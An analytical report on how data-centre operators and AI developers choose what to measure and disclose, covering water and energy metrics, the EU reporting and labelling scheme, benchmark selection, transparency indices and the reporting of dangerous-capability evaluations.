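Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, which takes less electricity than mechanical chilling. An operator who gives up evaporation can cut the site's WUE to zero, but the extra electricity may require water at a power station. The total is:

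water per IT kWh = WUE + PUE × water used per kWh generated

Suppose a site has a WUE of 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.15, and its power stations use 2 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour they generate. Its total water use, including at the power stations, is 0.2 + (1.15 × 2) = 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. Switching to dry cooling cuts the reported WUE to zero but raises the PUE to 1.30, so the total rises by 4% to 2.6 litres.

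The two designs use the same amount of water overall when generating their electricity takes 1.33 litres per kilowatt-hour, and dry cooling uses less when generation takes less than that. Even above that figure, a town short of water may reasonably prefer dry cooling if the power station using slightly more water is somewhere wetter.

Operators can follow the international standard for water usage effectiveness (WUE) without counting the water used to produce a site's energy. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 9* (2022) defines three categories of WUE. Category 1 does not deduct reused water, while category 2 deducts water that the site passes on for non-industrial reuse. Only category 3 adds the water used in energy production.

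### The energy, carbon and water of a Gemini prompt

Google's August 2025 paper *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops, and caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of the electricity, the host machines' processors and memory used 0.06, and idle reserve machines and building overhead used 0.02 each.

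Google also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 watt-hours, which it considers closer to existing studies. Counting only the AI chips lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 watt-hours, and including only the most efficient tenth of data centres lowers it further to 0.10. Google led with the larger figure, as it did with its fleet PUE.

Outside researchers' figures vary as well. Elsworth and colleagues cite two projects whose measurements of the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B, differed by a factor of about six. They also note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt without explaining what it covered, so nobody can properly compare it with Google's.

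Much of the criticism concerned water. Google counted only the water that cools its data centres. According to Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*, Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, objected that Google had compared this on-site figure with the highest total in Ren's earlier study, a total that included water used to generate electricity. ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* reports that Google rejected the criticism. The blogger Masley's *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* objects to the accusation that Google was "hiding" information, because it implies a deliberate decision to withhold it.

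Ren is right that the two figures don't match. The paper's boundary is also inconsistent, because it includes the carbon from generating the electricity but not the water. But that water explains little of the gap. At 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, it would add 0.48 millilitres to a median prompt and bring the total to 0.74. This is nearly triple Google's figure, but Ren's upper estimate, for the much older GPT-3, was 50 millilitres. Power stations would have to use roughly 200 litres per kilowatt-hour to close the gap, so most of it must come from different estimates of the energy used.

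The carbon dispute is about the accounting method. Google used market-based emissions, which credit a company for the clean energy it buys. Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use* reported that Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, who runs the research site Digiconomist, wanted location-based emissions, which reflect the local grid. Elsworth and colleagues give 2024 factors of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour (market-based) and 345 (location-based). Using the location-based factor, with the same 0.01 grams for making and maintaining the hardware, would raise a median prompt's emissions from 0.03 grams to about 0.09.

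The choice between market-based and location-based accounting matters less for the trend. The paper reports a 44-fold fall in emissions over a year, which would be about 35-fold with location-based factors, because most of the fall comes from a 33-fold drop in energy per prompt. Market-based accounting is a recognised standard, and Google published the figures needed to redo the calculation, so it is hard to accuse Google of concealment here.

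The choice of a median has received less attention and may matter more. AI Singapore's *Is Google’s Reveal of Gemini’s Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) objected that a median hides the most demanding uses, and that Google did not describe the length of a typical prompt or give totals. Elsworth and colleagues defend the median as closer to a typical user's experience, because a few very demanding prompts can raise an average.

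Google also calculates its median in an unusual way. It averages the energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. Suppose 60% of prompts go to a small model that uses 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, and 40% go to a large one that uses 2. The reported median would be 0.24 watt-hours, while the mean across all prompts would be 0.94. If the small model's share fell to 49%, the reported figure would jump to 2 watt-hours without either model changing. Part of the 33-fold fall could therefore reflect a different model handling the middle prompt, although Google attributes the fall to better models and busier machines. The figures also exclude the energy used to train the models.

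### Amazon's choice of water figure

Google's critics could draw on a published method, while a leak at Amazon gave outsiders a rare record of why a company preferred one boundary to another. SourceMaterial's *Amazon strategised about keeping water use secret* (2025), part of an investigation with The Guardian, described an internal memo from October 2022. At the time, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, was about to launch its Water Positive campaign, which promised to return more water than it used by 2030.

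The memo projected that AWS data centres would use 7.7 billion gallons of water a year by 2030, counting only "primary" use at the sites. Adding "secondary" use, the water needed to generate their electricity, would have doubled the size and budget of the campaign. AWS based its target on the primary figure. The memo also advised against publishing water volumes unless the lack of data undermined the programme or regulators required them, because disclosure was "a one-way door".

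Amazon replied that the memo was obsolete and "completely misrepresents" its current strategy, but declined to say which parts were out of date. Its spokeswoman, Margaret Callahan, said that other companies also leave out secondary use and that such documents are often changed or corrected in meetings. She also said AWS had cut its water use per kilowatt-hour by 40% since 2021. Ren told SourceMaterial that environmental scientists normally count both kinds of use.

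SourceMaterial reports that officials chose the smaller figure because they feared bad publicity over the full scale of Amazon's consumption. The passage it quotes about doubling the budget suggests that they weighed cost as well as publicity. According to that passage, including secondary use would not address any meaningful operational, regulatory or reputational risk, since customers and the media weren't paying attention to it.

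The choice also affects reported progress. AWS says it has reached 53% of its Water Positive goal. If counting secondary use doubled the amount of water AWS had to return, the same projects would bring it to about 27%.

The memo records that staff knew about the larger figure and discussed how it would look. It is still one planning document from one company, and the boundary it favoured is common in the industry. (Press accounts differ on the memo's figure for Amazon's total water use in 2021. SourceMaterial gives about 10.5 billion gallons and Futurism's *As the River Flows* gives 105 billion, which it equates to the use of 958,000 American households. The lower figure would leave each of those households about 30 gallons a day, which seems too little.)

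### Would other metrics do better?

Engineers have proposed several replacements for PUE and WUE, and each closes some gaps while leaving the operator a new choice to make.

Total-power usage effectiveness (TUE) counts server fans and power supplies as overhead. It multiplies PUE by the ratio of the power the servers receive to the power that reaches their electronics. If fans take 1 MW of the imaginary facility's 10 MW of IT power, and we ignore the power supplies, TUE starts at 12.6 ÷ 9 = 1.40. After the switch to warmer air, it rises to 12.8 ÷ 9 = 1.42, correctly showing that efficiency got worse, whereas PUE showed an improvement.

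TUE has been slow to catch on. A company that rents out space for other firms' servers often can't see inside them, as DatacenterDynamics explains. TUE also doesn't show whether the electronics are doing anything useful.

A WUE that includes power stations would show the trade-off between on-site and off-site water, but the result depends on the figure chosen for water used per kilowatt-hour generated. At 2 litres, the evaporative site in the earlier example uses less water than the dry one (2.5 litres against 2.6). The order reverses at 1 litre, with the dry site using 1.30 litres and the evaporative site 1.35. An operator free to choose between the local grid's average and the figure for a wind farm it has a contract with could therefore decide which site looks better. This would raise the same dispute over water that market-based accounting has raised over carbon.

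The most ambitious metric is useful work per unit of energy. *White Paper 32 CUE Usage Guidelines* (Belady, Azevedo and colleagues, 2010) lists "data center energy productivity" among The Green Grid's metrics. In principle this would solve the problem of idle servers, because switching them off would save energy without reducing the work done. But a search query, a bank transfer and an AI training run have no common unit, so the operator would have to define the work. Google's energy per prompt is a metric of this kind for one product, and a company could improve it by giving shorter answers.

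## Official data: what the EU's mandatory data centre reporting collected

The EU has taken some of these choices away from operators by collecting their meter readings and calculating PUE and WUE itself. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, a data centre must report every year if its servers, storage and network equipment have a combined nominal power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW). Operators send their reports to a European database, either directly or through a national scheme. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and the deadline is now 15 May.

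### Readings instead of ratios

Operators submit the total energy that enters the site, the energy measured at the UPS units that supply the IT equipment, and the volume of water the site takes in. The database divides total energy by IT energy to get PUE, and water volume by IT energy to get WUE. Operators also report about twenty other items, including floor area, installed IT power, reused heat and renewable energy by source.

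A regulator can check energy readings against other facts, but it can check almost nothing about a finished ratio. The imaginary facility with a PUE of 1.26 uses 110.4 million kilowatt-hours a year, 87.6 million of them for IT. Its operator could get the database to calculate 1.19 by reporting the true total and overstating the IT energy by 5.2 million kilowatt-hours. The total has to agree with the electricity supplier's bills, but nobody bills separately for IT energy in a data centre that serves only its owner, so the IT reading is probably easier to falsify. It would still have to be consistent with the site's installed power and its earlier reports.

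The regulation does not require an outside auditor to check any of this. Operators must keep a record of their metering points and devices for at least ten years, so an investigator could later find out where the meters were.

### Who reported in the first round

The consultancy EY and two research institutes analysed the first round of reports, which covered 2023, for the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). They counted 770 reporting data centres, 35% of an estimated 2,199. Germany had the best coverage, at 73%, while Sweden managed 7% and Portugal 5%. Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia contributed no usable reports. (Estonia sent ranges for three sites instead of figures.)

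The assessment's conclusion wrongly treats the 35% as a compliance rate. Only 608 of the 770 sites were known to be above the 500 kW reporting threshold. Nobody knows how many of the 2,199 are, because no member state could supply a full count and the estimate relies heavily on a voluntary online directory. Counting only those 608, compliance would be 28% if all 2,199 sites had to report and 55% if only half did.

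EY and its partners gave several reasons for the gaps, including that Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late and that Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. These problems can't explain much of what was still missing when the analysis closed in June 2025. The three countries then accounted for only 333 of the 1,429 missing sites, and Germany's coverage was the best in the EU.

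Another reason was colocation, where an operator rents out space and power to customers who own the servers. The operator may not know the capacity of its customers' servers, and contracts may stop it from sharing what it does know. That is a good reason for leaving out server capacity but a weaker one for leaving out PUE, because the rules place the IT meter at the UPS, which the operator presumably owns at most colocation sites.

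In a workshop poll, 75% of the 71 respondents found the reporting difficult or fairly difficult. In a separate survey, five of nine respondents called the instructions and definitions unclear.

### What the averages show

The average PUE was 1.36. Sites above 10 megawatts averaged 1.21, while those between 500 kW and 1 megawatt averaged 1.64. The average WUE was 0.58 litres per kilowatt-hour across the 458 sites that reported using some water. Including the sites that reported zero would lower this average.

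The PUE average also depends on a choice, in this case the regulator's. The regulation weights each site's PUE by its total energy use, which gives extra weight to wasteful sites. Suppose two sites each use 10 units of IT energy, and one uses 11 units in total and the other 20. Together they use 31 units for 20 units of IT energy, a PUE of 1.55. The EU method gives a higher figure:

(11 × 1.10 + 20 × 2.00) ÷ 31 = 1.68

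Weighting by IT energy would have given exactly 1.55. In the real data, dividing the average site's total energy by the average site's IT energy gives 1.28, below the published 1.36. The two calculations cover slightly different sets of sites, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the official method makes European data centres look less efficient than dividing the averages would.

The smallest sites offer a rough test of the disclosure theory, which predicts that firms that volunteer data should perform better than firms forced to report. Below 500 kW most reporting was voluntary, except in Germany, where the national threshold is 300 kW. EY and its partners suggested that the volunteers were probably more ambitious operators, but the national figures give this little support. Sites below 500 kW had a lower average PUE than those between 500 kW and 1 megawatt in France (1.63 against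 1.93) and Poland (1.63 against 1.69), but a higher one in the Netherlands (1.40 against 1.24) and Spain (1.87 against 1.59). Some of these groups contain only a handful of sites, so the figures do not clearly count against the theory either.

The trade-off between energy and water is clearer in Belgium, which had the lowest average PUE of any member state (1.15) and the highest average WUE (1.28). A few large operators dominate both figures.

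### Checks that catch mistakes but not gaming

The database had no automatic validation in the first round, so EY and its partners looked for implausible values afterwards. They counted a value as potentially unreliable if it was missing or fell outside an expected range.

| Check | Reliable | Sites flagged | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per square metre | 88.4% | 80 | Zero or implausibly low |
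| Full-load hours | 68.7% | 183 | Below 50, or more hours than a year contains |
| PUE | 86.1% | 94 | Missing or unrealistically high |
| WUE | 93.5% | 42 | Missing or unrealistically high |
| Overall | 76.8% | 151 | |

Full-load hours are the hours a site would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported. The check on full-load hours alone flagged 183 sites, more than the 151 flagged overall, so the 76.8% can't be the share of sites that passed every check. That share is at most 68.7%.

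Some other checks were very loose. One required a site's yearly energy use in kilowatt-hours to be greater than its installed power in kilowatts, which is true of any site that ran for the equivalent of more than an hour at full load. Even so, 2.8% of the sites failed it, almost certainly because someone had mixed up the units.

For PUE, the assessment recommends reviewing anything below 1.05 or above 2.50. This range will flag misplaced decimal points, along with some accurate but unusual values, such as the PUE of a new building whose cooling is running before its servers arrive. It won't flag an operator who has moved a meter or overstated IT energy to get from 1.26 to 1.19, since both values fall within the range.

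EY and its partners attributed the implausible values to measurement errors, typing errors, confused units, unusual operating conditions and a vague definition of server capacity. They did not test for deliberate misreporting. The 86.1% figure therefore shows only how many PUE values were present and plausible, a much lower standard than accuracy.

### Signs from later rounds

Missing data remained a problem. In September 2025 the Uptime Institute (2025) found that 27% of reporting Dutch facilities, with 48% of the reported floor space, had not reported their total and IT energy use, so they had no PUE or WUE. These facilities were on average about two and a half times as large as the others. Large sites tend to have better PUEs, so firms were not obviously hiding bad results, though a large site may also have more to lose from reporting a bad PUE. Operators could cite technical difficulty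 as a reason for missing data only in the first reporting period.

*EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) cites a Euronews report in which an unnamed Commission official said that only half of the 770 data centres required to report had done so in 2026. But 770 is the number that reported in the first round, including about a hundred below 500 kW, so someone probably confused the number that reported with the number required to. If "half" is right, many operators were still ignoring their legal duty to report in its third year.

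### The confidentiality clause

Outsiders can't check most of these figures because Article 5(5) of the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep each site's data confidential. The article classes all such data as information affecting operators' commercial interests. The public gets national and EU averages, and breakdowns by size or type only for categories with at least three sites.

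In April 2026 the journalists' collective Investigate Europe reported that the clause followed text from Microsoft and the industry association DIGITALEUROPE. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament raised the issue in a letter. Matching text is good evidence of where a clause came from, but the Commission may also have had its own reasons. The regulation's preamble gives two: the Energy Efficiency Directive protects trade secrets, and it requires the database to be public "on an aggregated level".

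Neither reason quite supports a blanket rule. The directive requires operators to publish information about their data centres and exempts only what trade secrecy or confidentiality law protects, whereas the clause makes everything from floor area to refrigerants confidential. The clause also relies on exceptions in the EU's laws on access to documents and to environmental information. The environmental law requires authorities to read its exceptions narrowly and weigh the public interest in each case, which is hard to reconcile with deciding in advance that every figure is confidential. However, competitors can infer from a site's energy use how full it is, and a colocation operator may have good reason to keep that from customers who are negotiating rents.

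For the official assessment, EY and its partners signed a confidentiality declaration and received anonymised data that gave locations only by country. They therefore couldn't compare an operator's reported PUE with the figures in its marketing, such as the PUEs Google publishes for individual campuses. That comparison would be the most direct test for gaming.

The clause also leaves some individual sites' data exposed, because its three-site minimum applies to the breakdowns but not to national averages. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had only one reporting site, so their national "averages" are that site's figures. Malta's figures are 0.64 megawatts of installed IT power, a PUE of 1.40 and a total energy use of 7.95 million kilowatt-hours. Dividing the total by the PUE gives 5.68 million kilowatt-hours of IT energy, slightly more than the 5.61 million the site's equipment could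 have used at full power all year, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

Operators gain little by making a confidential figure look better, so the early data may be less gamed than what they submit once each site has a public grade.

### An A-to-G label for each site

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted rules for such a grade. According to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*, the database will produce an electronic label for each site, with a letter from A to G for PUE and another for WUE. The label will also show the site's location and size category, whether the site can adjust its demand to help the grid, and whether it is ready to reuse waste heat. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

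In March, the European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) set the upper PUE limits at 1.15 for class A, 1.25 for B and 1.35 for C. A revised draft followed on 2 July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. The adopted rules keep 1.15 as the limit for A and put data centres with a PUE above 1.9 in G. The first-round average of 1.36 would have narrowly missed class C under the March limits.

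For WUE, class A ends at 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour and class G begins above 1.0. Microsoft had proposed a more lenient scale, with the best class below 0.3 and the worst above 2.0, arguing that climate and cooling technology affect the figure. A site that matched the Belgian averages would get an A for energy and a G for water under the adopted rules, but Microsoft's scale would not have put it in the worst water class.

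The industry association CCIA objected to the rating scheme's whole design in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026). Its objection about geography is reasonable, since it will be hard for a site in Greece to match one in Finland. The Commission addresses this with an explanation that accompanies the label and covers climate, age, size and local water stress. It intends the grades mainly for comparing sites in the same region.

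Operators still take the readings used for the label. The database issues the label from information they submit, according to the law firm Philip Lee's explanation of the draft. The 2024 reporting rules behind the label do not provide for independent verification.

A firm can raise its reported share of renewable energy within the rules by buying certificates separately from its power. In the first round, data centres attributed 87% of their energy to renewable sources, although renewables supplied only about 45% of the EU's electricity. These certificates, called guarantees of origin, accounted for about 70% of the renewable energy they reported. Mereu objects that certificates have to match consumption only over a year, so a site that runs on coal or gas at night can still count as green. Google used the same market-based accounting for its carbon figures, which raises the same dispute.

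Parliament and the Council had two months from September to object to the label rules. That period ended in late November 2026, unless either asked for an extension. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the Commission plans a first review by the end of 2028.

The EU may follow the reporting requirement with binding limits. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) describes a consultation on minimum standards that runs until 14 December 2026, with a legislative proposal planned for the second quarter of 2027. Mereu lists the limits under discussion as a PUE below 1.5 for existing sites by 2030, and for new sites a design PUE below 1.3 and a measured PUE below 1.4 within three years. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) calls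 minimum standards premature because too few reporting rounds have produced reliable data. That complaint is reasonable given the state of the first round, but it is weaker because so many operators failed to report.

### Looking for clusters below the limits

Class limits give researchers a new way to look for gaming. A PUE of 1.26 is barely worse than one of 1.25, but under the March limits it would get a C instead of a B. If operators adjust their figures to reach the better class, too many sites will appear just below the limit and too few just above it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the parts of a histogram away from the limit, then compare the number of sites near the limit with the number the curve predicts.

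The small number of sites in Europe's data will make this difficult. If 680 sites, about as many as had a usable PUE in the first round, were spread evenly between 1.1 and 2.0, a band 0.01 wide would hold seven or eight. By chance alone, a given band would hold 12 or more about 8% of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. Across six class limits, the chance of at least one band holding 15 or more rises to about 6%. Researchers would do better to pool several years of data or look for the same pattern at every limit. They would also need the underlying PUEs, since they can't tell from the letters alone where in a class a site falls.

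A real cluster could also have innocent causes. An operator just above a limit has a good reason to buy better cooling, which the label is meant to encourage. Engineers may design new buildings to meet a round number or a national limit, such as the PUE of 1.2 that Germany and the Netherlands require of new data centres. Estimates could also produce clusters. If an operator without a proper IT meter estimates its IT energy by dividing its total energy by the building's design PUE, the PUE in the database will equal the design PUE. Design values that end in 5, such as 1.15 or 1.25, would fall exactly on the March limits and count towards the better class.

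Timing can rule out some of these explanations. Clusters that existed before the label can't be a response to it. The March draft appeared before the May 2026 deadline for reporting on 2025, so operators could already have known the limits when they filled in those reports. The rounds covering 2023 and 2024 are the cleanest baseline, although the first is full of errors.

Comparing the total and IT energy readings would be a better test. Improving the cooling lowers total energy and leaves IT energy about the same, while moving a meter upstream or overstating the IT reading raises reported IT energy and leaves the total the same. Real growth in computing raises both. The Commission holds both readings for every site that reports them, so it could check which pattern is more common among sites that have just moved into a better class.

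## Document counts: which benchmarks and evaluation details AI developers publish

AI developers have no equivalent of the EU's formulas for data centres. Each developer decides which tests to run on a new model and which results to announce. In 2025, nearly two thirds of the benchmarks that leading developers publicised appeared in only one company's announcements. Researchers got this figure by counting the benchmarks in those announcements, a method that shows how often developers' choices differ but little about why.

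### Benchmarks that only one developer uses

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) manually recorded every benchmark mentioned in the blog posts and press releases announcing 139 models that eleven developers released in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and four Chinese companies. Of the 231 benchmarks found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

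The most common benchmark was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%. Anyone comparing two models from their announcements may therefore find few benchmarks in common.

The 63.2% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it gives a benchmark that one company used once the same weight as one that almost everybody uses. If eleven developers each reported the same ten benchmarks plus five that nobody else used, 55 of the 65 benchmarks (85%) would have a single user, yet two thirds of each developer's scores would be comparable with everyone else's. The actual overlap is smaller, since more than half of the announcements left out even the most popular benchmark.

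Developers select existing benchmarks far more often than they create their own. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks, 16% of the total, that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. OpenAI accounted for ten of them. Of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used, at least 110 came from someone else, since at most 36 could be the developer's own. About 53% of the 36 were released in 2025, compared with 28% of all benchmarks. Developers may be creating more of their own benchmarks, or they may adopt their own sooner than other people's.

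The people who write benchmarks increasingly work in industry. Among the authors of all 231, 43.9% had an industry affiliation and 39.0% an academic one. For benchmarks published in 2025 the split was 49.3% to 33.0%, and among those that Western developers used, the industry share was 64.5%. (These percentages count people, so one benchmark with hundreds of authors can outweigh dozens from small teams.)

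Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have used it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Some of this is defensible, because hard programming problems require reasoning, but changing the label also lets a developer present a good coding score as a strength in something else.

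Making all developers use the most popular benchmarks would not necessarily help. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the test came after that report. The criticism doesn't seem to have deterred developers, though these figures don't show that it made the test more popular, since much of the year was still to come.

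The dataset covers announcements, not model cards, and none of its 231 benchmarks tests for bias or safety problems. Developers usually put such results in model cards, so their absence from the dataset is weak evidence that nobody ran the tests. The data also cover only one year. One author categorised the benchmarks and the others reviewed the categories. Bohacek used to work at Google DeepMind.

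### Reporting on social impact

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 183 later sources, 152 of which came entirely from outsiders. It scored coverage of seven topics from 0 to 3: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it. Developers averaged 0.72 and outside evaluators 2.62.

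That gap is good evidence that developers skip topics, but much weaker evidence that outsiders do better work when both cover the same topic. A developer's report scores zero on every topic it omits, whereas Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for those same topics, so the studies were bound to have something to report on them.

The trend over time is more informative. Reuel and colleagues' quarterly average scores, weighted by the number of models, give the following yearly averages for developers' own reports.

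| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | 2025, first three quarters (47 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental costs | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Sensitive content | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Performance gaps between groups | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Bias | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Financial costs | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Privacy | 0.06 | 0.23 |

Environmental reporting fell by far the most. Reuel and colleagues also stress a decline in reporting on bias, but that decline is much smaller, and the bias score for the third quarter of 2025 was the highest since early 2023. The 2022 sample is small and the mix of developers has changed since then, so the records of individual companies are a useful check. Google gave full environmental details for its GLaM model in 2021 and none for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Meta still got the top environmental score for Llama 4, but its bias score fell from 3 for Llama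 2 to 1 for Llama 4.

These trends cover only what developers published at release, so they would miss later disclosures such as Google's August 2025 paper on the energy and water used by a Gemini prompt.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who work for developers, on condition of anonymity. One called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies don't want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything". Another described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Such direct evidence of motive is rare, but a handful of anonymous interviews can't show how common the motive is.

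Other gaps had more mundane causes. One non-profit developer rents its computing power, and some providers won't reveal even the data centre's postcode, which makes emissions hard to calculate. Several interviewees complained that nobody has good methods for measuring some of these impacts.

### Why the Transparency Index fell by 17 points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of disclosures about foundation models (general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots). It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much computing it used to train its main model. Two members of the team scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney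 each got 14.

Roughly two thirds of that 17-point fall comes from changes in which companies the index covers. Four of the 13 companies were new in 2025. They averaged 21.5 and included the two with the lowest scores. The nine companies that appeared in both years fell by only 5 or 6 points on average, and two of them, IBM and Writer, improved a lot.

Even the smaller fall doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison. Wan and colleagues replaced or revised 91 of the 100 indicators, often to make them stricter. In 2025 they also prepared the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own in 2024. Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high, partly because they use the reports to release new information. Mistral's score dropped by 37 points, but its 2024 score was for a model that anyone could download and its 2025 score was for a closed one.

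Disclosures that individual companies dropped are better evidence of a retreat. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs published the computing, energy and carbon emissions for its 2024 model but not for its 2025 model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

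Companies disclosed least about their training data. On average, they met 15% of the indicators on the data's size, make-up and accessibility, 25% of those on how people use the model, and 26% of those on computing. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key environmental information. Meta reported that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method, which Google used for Gemini.

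Companies also tend to publish test results but withhold what readers need to check them. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model had already seen some of the answers. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

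The index records whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. Companies can also aim for a high score. Wan and colleagues supplied example answers for the first time in 2025, and almost every IBM answer copied their format. Copying the format isn't gaming the index if the answers are informative, since the index is meant to get companies to disclose more.

### What the reports on weapons tests left out

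A company can publish a test result without giving readers enough detail to interpret it. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, deals with this problem for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It is a checklist in six parts:

- Relevance: which threat the test relates to, what results would establish or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer.
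- Construction: how many questions there are, what type they are, and who or what graded the answers.
- Elicitation, meaning the effort to get the model's best performance: which version the testers used, which safeguards were switched on, and how they prompted it.
- Results: average scores, the margin of error and the number of runs.
- Comparison: how human experts did on the same test, or some alternative if there is no human score.
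- Interpretation: what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and whether anyone disagreed.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), three of the researchers who wrote STREAM, then used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to compare the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and all three then settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

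Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. The documentation for each individual test met fewer criteria, because each developer left out details that another included. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report.

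None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the evidence that would have overturned its conclusion. Security plausibly justifies the first two omissions, because weapons questions and effective prompts could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed and letting an independent body check the prompting. Security is a weaker excuse for the third. A developer might reasonably answer that it weighs all the evidence together and can't reduce that to a rule, but it could still describe what evidence would be worrying.

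The o3 report shows how much the missing detail can matter. OpenAI used a virology test in a format where the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio, which created the test, later required both models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. This improvement in a potentially dangerous skill did not appear in the easier format. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI was not avoiding an established method.

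Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was slightly better than its predecessors but not how it compared with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test the experts had taken a harder version than the model, so that comparison favours Gemini.

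Three reports from one spring are a very small sample, and STREAM didn't exist when the companies wrote them. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were unusually detailed. Some other developers published too little to score, so the typical report at the time was probably worse.

*Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports also leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and what access they had to the model. This makes it hard to judge how independent a third-party evaluation was.

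### A score of 70% and no pass mark

The most serious omission is the score at which a developer would consider its model dangerous. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish test results and then declare their models safe enough without explaining how the results support that conclusion.

OpenAI concluded that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities, partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of those challenges without using the internet, but as Stein-Perlman points out, OpenAI never said what score would be sufficient. Readers therefore can't check the conclusion, since a pass mark of 60% would mean the model had already passed, while 80% would mean it was ten points short and the next version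 might pass. Without a mark fixed in advance, OpenAI could call 70% insufficient this time and 85% insufficient next time. The 70% score doesn't prove OpenAI's conclusion wrong, because the company also relied on a second, more realistic kind of test.

Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests, but Stein-Perlman objects that it mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests determined its conclusion.

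A pass mark also means little unless the developer fixes the testing conditions. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to give the model several attempts and got about 0.72. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model would have been judged safe under the first method and dangerous under the second. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one of its models on a set of research tasks, while the independent evaluator METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman admits cherry-picking these examples, so they show that developers sometimes fail to draw out a model's full abilities, but not how often. They fit the earlier point that a low score on a dangerous-capability test is both reassuring and easy to get.

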